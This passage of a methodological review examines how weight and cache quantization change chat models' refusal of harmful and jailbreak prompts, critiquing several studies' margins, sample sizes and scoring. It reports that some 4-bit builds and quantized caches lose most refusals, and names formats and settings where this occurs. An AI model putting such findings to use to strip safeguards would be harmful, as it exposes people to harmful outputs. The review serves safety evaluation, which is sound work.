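With the flat prior, the verdicts match those of the equivalence test. The narrow prior represents a strong belief that quantization rarely shifts compliance by more than 2 points. It puts 99.7% of its probability inside the margin before any testing, so the 200-prompt evaluation appears to establish equivalence even though its data contributed almost nothing. With this prior, even the build that became 5 points more compliant has a 79% chance of being within the margin. A developer who is free to choose the prior can therefore get a build approved without testing it properly.

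A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, for example that the shift is exactly zero and that it comes from some wider distribution. Unlike a p-value, it can support the hypothesis of no change, but its value depends on how wide the alternative is. For the 200-prompt result, the factor in favour of no change is 1.0 if the alternative has a standard deviation of 1 point, 1.8 for 5 points and 6.1 for 20 points. The factor rises because an alternative that includes very large shifts predicts the same data poorly.

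Testing for exactly zero change, like the difference test, can find strong evidence of a change that is too small to matter. For the 5,000-prompt result, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the Bayes factor is about 50 to 1 against no change, even though the shift is almost certainly within the margin. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the hypothesis that the shift is inside the margin with the hypothesis that it is outside.

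Bayesian methods can also help evaluators decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian optimal stopping for language-model evaluations. In its example, 200 tasks of 1,000 items each, run five times, take a million model calls. But stopping as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95% doesn't keep the rate of wrong approvals below 5% for a build whose true shift is at the margin. Evaluators who need that guarantee have to check the rule by simulation. They should also fix the prior in writing along with the margin, and report the result under a flat prior as well.

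## What published studies of quantized models support

Published studies give good evidence that some 4-bit builds refuse far fewer harmful requests than their originals. The evidence that other builds are unchanged is much weaker, because most studies set no margin and many used too few prompts to meet a narrow one. Few publish all the counts a reader needs. Unless otherwise noted, the minimum detectable effects and smallest certifiable margins below are calculated from the studies' published numbers rather than reported in the studies.

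### Two shifts in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* comes closest to the procedure described so far. It uses paired prompts, a 5-point margin, an 8-bit null comparison and some human labels. In it, Ege Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights in two settings. In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. In the free start, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated its reply from the first token. Each build produced one reply per prompt with greedy decoding, so the number of replies per build equals the number of distinct prompts.

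| 4-bit build | Shift | 90% interval | Churn | Minimum detectable effect | Smallest certifiable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | +6.2 | +3.3 to +9.1 | 18.0% | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, forced start | 0.0 | −3.0 to +3.0 | 18.5% | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, forced start | −1.6 | −3.6 to +0.4 | 8.0% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, free start | −2.3 | −5.8 to +1.3 | about 19% | 6.1 | 6.4 |
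| Llama-3.2-3B, free start | −10.3 | −13.5 to −7.0 | 16.8% | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, free start | +3.8 | +0.7 to +6.8 | about 14% | 5.2 | 5.5 |

(The paper gives the intervals in the second and third rows. The others follow from its counts or its 95% intervals.)

Llama-3.2-3B's fall on jailbreak prompts is the clearest result, since the whole interval lies below −5 points. Qwen2.5-3B's rise with a forced start is statistically significant (p = 0.0019 after correction), but the true rise could still be within the 5-point margin. The other two forced-start comparisons establish equivalence within that margin, and the remaining free-start comparisons are inconclusive. Kaya is right that Qwen3-4B shows no significant shift in either setting after correction, but the data on jailbreak prompts are compatible with a rise of more than 6 points.

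The study was only just large enough for its 5-point margin. With 562 prompts and 18.5% churn, a build with no true shift had about a 73% chance of passing the equivalence test. Llama-3.2-3B passed, but a failure would have been only weak evidence of a real shift.

The results for the 8-bit builds support the assumption that 8-bit rounding has little effect on these models. In the forced start, the builds changed 3.0% to 10.1% of the labels, but the shifts were between −1.2 and +0.7 points, and all three calculated 90% intervals stay within 3.5 points of zero. The server can't have caused the label changes, because when Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same 16-bit weights for two of the models, every reply came out identical.

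Pooling the three forced-start comparisons would have hidden a 6.2-point rise in how often the Qwen2.5-3B build continued into harmful content. Across all three models, 138 labels moved toward harmful output and 112 moved away, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.11). The pooled shift is +1.5 points, with a calculated 90% interval from about 0 to +3.1. It would therefore pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even if the three models' results on each prompt were perfectly correlated.

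The free-start results also show how estimates from small samples can be exaggerated. When quantized to 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts 14.5 percentage points less often, and Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often (both p < 0.001). On the 400 fresh prompts, the decrease for Llama shrank to 10.3 points and the increase for Qwen to 3.8.

### An equivalence result that human labels leave open

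The finding of equivalence for Llama-3.2-3B depends on the judge's labels, which give the interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points. Kaya's own blind labels of the same replies give a shift of +0.7 points with a 90% interval from −9.1 to +10.7, which is far too wide to establish equivalence at a 5-point margin.

The interval from the human labels is wide because Kaya labelled only 50 of the 458 pairs in which the judge gave both replies the same verdict. At 18.5% churn, an ordinary evaluation with about 50 prompts would give an interval of the same width. The plan was to label another 100 of these pairs if the judge and the human labels agreed poorly. This happened for two of the three models, but Kaya didn't label the extra pairs.

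The judge's narrow interval is therefore only as reliable as the judge, which agreed with the human labels on 81% of Llama-3.2-3B's replies.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift also depends on the labels. With a forced start, the 4-bit build became more harmful by 6.2 points under the main judge, 11.0 under Llama Guard and 19.4 under the human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The whole interval is above the 5-point margin under Llama Guard and the human labels, but not under the main judge.

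### Rounding errors of the same size, different shifts

A 4-bit build differs from its original by a rounding error in every weight. To test whether any errors of that size would have changed the models in the same way, or whether their pattern mattered, Kaya added artificial errors to 16-bit copies of the model. Three copies received the real errors shuffled within small groups of weights, three received random noise of the same size, and a mirror copy received the real errors with their signs reversed.

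The six random copies of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by between −2.5 and +2.7 points and averaged +0.4. The random copies of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by between −7.3 and +6.5 points and averaged −1.1. The mirror copies moved in the opposite direction to the real builds, by −3.0 and +3.7 points. Neither shift was significant alone, but each mirror copy differed clearly from its real build. The direction of each shift therefore seems to come from the specific rounding error, not from a general tendency of the model to shift one way when its weights are disturbed.

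The spread of the shifts is more useful to an evaluator than their average, which is near zero. After subtracting sampling noise, the true shifts of the six copies of Llama-3.2-3B with random noise in their weights have a standard deviation of very roughly 4.5 points. If shifts are normally distributed around zero with that spread, compliance would change by more than 5 points in about one in four such copies. Six copies are too few for a good estimate, and models with random noise in their weights aren't deployed, but the real builds in the same study vary just as much. The table gives their shifts, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

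| 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default format of MLX, Apple's library | +6.2 (+2.8 to +9.8) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| AWQ | +4.8 (+1.4 to +8.2) | +1.0 (−3.0 to +4.8) |
| GPTQ | unusable build | −5.2 (−9.2 to −1.2) |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | −0.7 (−4.1 to +2.7) | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M, a format of the program llama.cpp | −1.2 (−4.4 to +2.1) | +2.5 (−0.8 to +6.0) |

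An evaluator who tested only the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B could have declared it equivalent to the original within 5 points, but would have been wrong to say the same of the default build. Kaya concludes that each build must be compared with its original. The table supports this because the prompts and judge are the same within each column.

The paper also reports that Q4_K_M shifts neither model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the results establish equivalence at the paper's own margin. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 90% interval ends at about +5.3, just outside that margin, so the paper found no significant shift but did not establish equivalence.

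One of Kaya's checks gave a misleading result on a small sample. To confirm that the artificial errors were built correctly, Kaya added the real rounding error back to the 16-bit weights, which should produce a copy that behaves almost exactly like the 4-bit build. On the first 150 prompts, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by +0.7 points and the real build by +4.7, so the check appeared to have failed. On all 562 prompts, the copy shifted by +4.8 points (95% interval +1.2 to +8.4), close to the real build's +6.2. At 18% churn, the minimum detectable effect with 150 prompts is 9.7 points, and a run of that size would miss a true shift of 6.2 points more than half the time.

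### Ten builds with large losses of refusal

Kadadekar's study of builds that still write well but refuse less covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Forty are GGUF files (the format that llama.cpp reads), including the baselines, and 11 are AWQ or GPTQ builds. In ten combinations, text quality held or nearly held while refusal fell by 11.4 to 68.2 points (the abstract gives the lower figure as 12). Seven of those ten are AWQ or GPTQ builds.

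Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) lists 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreak prompts for each combination. The report is not peer reviewed, but its data match the paper's. All ten published drops in refusal rate are multiples of 1/220, so the rate evidently pools the two sets. The worst build, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refused 56 of the 220 prompts, compared with 206 for the 16-bit version.

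Detecting a change that large takes far fewer than 220 prompts. If 68% of prompts move from refusal to compliance and none move back, ten prompts give an 81% chance of at least six changed labels, which is enough for a significant exact test. For the smallest of the ten drops, 11.4 points, about 120 prompts are enough at 20% churn. Banterhearts gives a minimum detectable effect of 18.3 points, which is larger than several of the ten drops, but this figure matches the formula for two separate samples of 117 prompts at a rate of 50%. A paired test on 220 prompts has a minimum detectable effect of about 6 points at 10% churn and 8.4 points at 20%.

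The serious objection to the large drops is therefore the scoring, not sampling error. A response was counted as a refusal if it contained one of about 15 typical phrases. The AWQ and GPTQ builds often refused in unusual words, so this method missed many of their refusals. For the GPTQ build of phi-2, it gave a refusal rate of 3.2%, while a judge model gave 41.9%. For the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the drop shrinks by about a third under the judge, from 68 percentage points to 44, but is still very large.

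Whether one of the smaller drops exceeds Kadadekar's 10-point cutoff depends on how refusals are scored. By the phrase list, the refusal rate of a 3-bit GGUF build of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 13.6 points. Under the judge, no build in that 3-bit format changed by more than 8.2 points. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten rows changed category when Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies. This is hard to reconcile with the 8.2-point maximum unless the category still depended on the phrase list.

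The cutoff also applies to the observed drop, without an interval, so a build whose true drop is exactly 10 points has about an even chance of being measured above or below it.

The software could also have caused the AWQ and GPTQ drops, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and those builds with other libraries. The baselines appear to belong to the GGUF group, and for the two largest models the baseline was an 8-bit file. Running the unquantized original in both set-ups would show how much of the drop comes from the software. Kaya made this comparison for two runtimes and found no significant difference between the 16-bit versions (+2.5 and +0.8 points).

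Among the builds in Q4_K_M and three larger GGUF formats, judged refusal never changed by more than 2.7 points, or 6 prompts in 220. If a row with a 2.7-point change had only six changed labels, all toward compliance, the 90% interval would reach 4.5 points. If churn, the share of labels that changed in either direction, was 10%, the interval would reach 6.2 points. A row with a change of this size therefore supports a 5-point margin only in the best case and can't support a 3-point one. Without the churn, a reader can't tell which case applies. Kadadekar states that the study's tolerance bands are practical ones and that it ran no formal equivalence test.

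### Is "safety-neutral" an equivalence result?

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, describe ordinary quantization as "usually safety-neutral". They tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 responses. The attack success rate at 4 bits stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

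This count records only the direction of each change, so it doesn't establish equivalence. A model whose compliance fell by 10 points would count toward the seven as "the same or lower", although its safety behaviour would have changed a great deal.

A count of signs is also weak evidence that compliance didn't rise. If quantization had no effect on average and each model were equally likely to move either way, at least seven of nine would show no rise about 9% of the time, so the count doesn't show a tendency toward safety at the usual 5% level. It also doesn't rule out small harms. A build that is truly 2 points more compliant, tested on 200 prompts with 10% churn, would show no rise about 19% of the time and would then be counted among the models that didn't become more compliant.

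Counting each model once also gives SmolLM3-3B's 17.5-point rise the same weight as a tiny fall. That rise alone adds 1.9 points to the average over nine models. The seven models that did not rise would have to fall by an average of 2.5 points to cancel it.

The 322,000 responses cover 161 configurations, which leaves only 2,000 for each. Those could be 2,000 prompts answered once or 100 prompts answered twenty times. Prasad and Pal report how unstable the models' decisions were at a given temperature, with one measure reaching 53.0% at temperature 1. Measuring this instability normally takes several replies to the same prompt. The table uses the earlier example for repeated sampling, with 10% churn between the builds and 6% between reruns of either build.

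| Distinct prompts | Replies to each | Smallest certifiable margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 5 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 10 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 20 | 6.1 points |

Running the same 100 prompts at six temperatures still repeats the prompts, so averaging the results would not be as informative as using 600 different prompts. At temperature 0, repeated replies are nearly identical, so the margin of error would be even wider.

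None of this affects the 17.5-point rise, which about 65 prompts would detect at 25% churn. The study is therefore good evidence that 4-bit quantization can seriously damage at least one model, but weaker evidence that it leaves the others unaffected.

Prasad and Pal argue that temperature is a larger risk than quantization, because raising it makes decisions much less stable even when the average rate barely moves. Kaya's sampled runs are consistent with this. At temperature 0.7, two runs of the same 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of forced-start prompts, and a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%. By this measure, quantizing the model added little disagreement beyond what rerunning it produced. At 4 bits, however, Qwen2.5-3B's individual labels became measurably less stable, and its responses became more harmful on average.

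### Lost refusals in quantized caches

Quantizing a model's cache can do more damage than quantizing its weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their five test sets contain 1,894 prompts, but 541 test instruction following, leaving 1,353 for safety. The main results come from the 520 requests in AdvBench.

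With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 90.3% of the requests it had refused at full precision. Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate rose from 0.8% with a 3-bit cache to 91.8% with a 2-bit one. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3% for Mistral-7B, so a developer monitoring it would probably not have noticed the change in compliance.

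These percentages count only refusals that became compliance, so they can be large even when the compliance rate hasn't changed. In Kaya's forced-start data for Llama-3.2-3B, the 16-bit model refused 390 requests. The 4-bit build complied with 52 of those but refused 52 others that the 16-bit model had complied with, so the net shift was zero. By the measure of Xu and colleagues, the 4-bit build still lost 13.3% of its refusals, almost as large a share as Mistral-7B lost.

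The forced start is an extreme case because it puts many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing. On plain AdvBench requests, a model that refuses nearly everything has few compliant replies that could turn into refusals, so the measure should be close to the net shift. If Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, changes in the other direction could have cancelled the loss only if the model originally refused at most slightly more than half the requests. How to interpret the 15.2% for Mistral-7B depends more on that model's original refusal rate.

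Llama-3.1-8B lost about 4 of its 484 refusals after quantization. Compliance can rise only through lost refusals, so the 95% upper limit on the rise is about 1.8 points, whatever happened on the 36 prompts the model had not refused before. On these requests and with this judge, the quantized build passes a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

Four lost refusals, however, are too few to measure how well a fix works. One of the fixes that Xu and colleagues tested reduced the loss in Llama-3.1-8B from about four refusals to one, listed in their table as a 75.3% recovery. If the three restored refusals are the only difference, the p-value is 0.25. Xu and colleagues say elsewhere that this model leaves no room to measure a recovery. For Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache, the fix reduced lost refusals from 91.8% to 2.7%, a difference large enough to be clear at any sensible sample size.

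The study also warns against treating "8-bit" as a single condition. In vLLM, which many companies use to serve models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another. It lost 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced values. In Kadadekar's earlier test, an 8-bit cache changed fewer than 1% of labels. An evaluator who assumed that 8 bits are harmless and used any of these as a null comparison could have got anything from almost no churn to a serious loss of safety.

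### Rates without counts, and replies without new prompts

Developers sometimes claim that their own quantized releases are equivalent to the original models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that quantization "maintains safety" and reports that the 16-bit model refused 88.9% of harmful requests, the 8-bit model 89.7% and the 4-bit model 88.5%. The models complied with 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% of harmless requests, respectively.

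The 4-bit build refused 0.4 percentage points less often, but the rates alone don't show whether that supports the claim. If 10% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance, a test of 300 prompts would give a 90% interval for the rise in compliance from −2.6 to +3.4 points. About 1,060 prompts would bring the upper end below 2 points. The developer could settle this by publishing the size of the test and the number of prompts that changed in each direction. The published rates also pool all areas of harm.

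Testing both harmful and harmless requests was good practice. The claim may well be true, but like the 16 capability claims in Singh's audit, it comes without a margin.

Some other studies look larger than they are because they collect several replies to each prompt. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a model should refuse, and averages the attack success rate over three random seeds. This produces 2,817 replies from only 939 prompts, though that is still one of the larger safety sets. At 10% churn, its smallest certifiable margin is 3.0 points with one reply per prompt, or about 2.3 points with three if reruns have 6% churn.

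*Q-resafe* (2025) generates 49 replies to each request in some tests, varying the temperature and the other sampling settings. If an attack counts as successful when any of the 49 replies complies, the resulting rate measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds and can't be compared directly with Kaya's or Kadadekar's rates.

Later papers can obscure these differences when they summarise earlier ones. Xu and colleagues cite *Q-resafe* for "consistent safety degradation across 66 quantized variants", but Kaya attributes the 66 variants to a different audit, which found that no quantization method was consistently the safest.

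### How far the differences explain the disagreement

Low power explains part of the disagreement. The table compares the sizes of the studies, using the measured churn for Kaya and an assumed 10% for the others.

| Study | Distinct prompts per comparison | Minimum detectable effect | Smallest certifiable margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya, forced start | 562 | 3.3 to 5.1 points | 3.5 to 5.3 points |
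| Kaya, free start | 400 | 5.2 to 6.1 points | 5.5 to 6.4 points |
| Kadadekar, refusal | 220 | 6.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Xu and colleagues, AdvBench | 520 | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Prasad and Pal | at most 2,000 | 2.0 points or more | 2.1 points or more |

None of these designs had 80% power to establish equivalence within 2 points at the stated churn. When one study reports a 3-point change and another reports none, the results may be compatible. Much of the apparent conflict over small shifts probably consists of such compatible results.

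Statistical power can't explain the largest conflicts between studies. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B in three of the same formats. In this table, a plus sign means more compliance, or less refusal.

| Build of Llama-3.2-3B | Kadadekar | Kaya, free start |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | +22.7 points | +1.0 points |
| GPTQ | +20.9 points | −5.2 points |
| Q4_K_M | within 2.7 points of zero | +2.5 points |

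The two studies agree on Q4_K_M, but they differ by more than 20 points on both AWQ and GPTQ. The sampling error of such a difference is about 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The studies used different judges, prompts, calibration data and software, and any of these could be responsible.

Kaya's own results give a rough idea of how much each could contribute, because they include comparisons in which little else changed:

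- **Build.** On the same jailbreak prompts and with the same judge, the shifts of Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit builds ran from −16.0 to +2.5 points, a range of 18.5.
- **Prompts.** The same default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by −10.3 points on jailbreaks, −5.0 on SORRY-Bench, −2.0 on plain harmful requests and zero with a forced start.
- **Labels.** The same pairs of replies from Qwen2.5-3B gave +6.2 points under one judge, +11.0 under another and +19.4 under human labels.

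Sampling error inflates all three ranges, especially the last, because the human estimate is so imprecise. Even so, builds, prompts and labels each seem able to change a result by more than a typical margin. Kaya argues that audits can disagree about the same model because each build has its own rounding error. The range across builds supports this, but the ranges across prompts and labels are large enough that the build may not be the main cause of a particular disagreement.

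Scoring probably explains some of the 20-point gap. Using the judge shrank the drop for Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build by about a third. If the same share of the drop disappeared for Llama-3.2-3B's AWQ build, about 15 points would remain, still far from Kaya's result. The rest could come from the calibration text, the software or the prompts. Nearly half of Kadadekar's prompts were plain AdvBench requests, while Kaya tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B only on jailbreaks.

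Running the two AWQ files on both sets of prompts, with the same software and the same judge, would distinguish between most of these explanations. A hundred prompts from each set would probably be enough for a gap this large.
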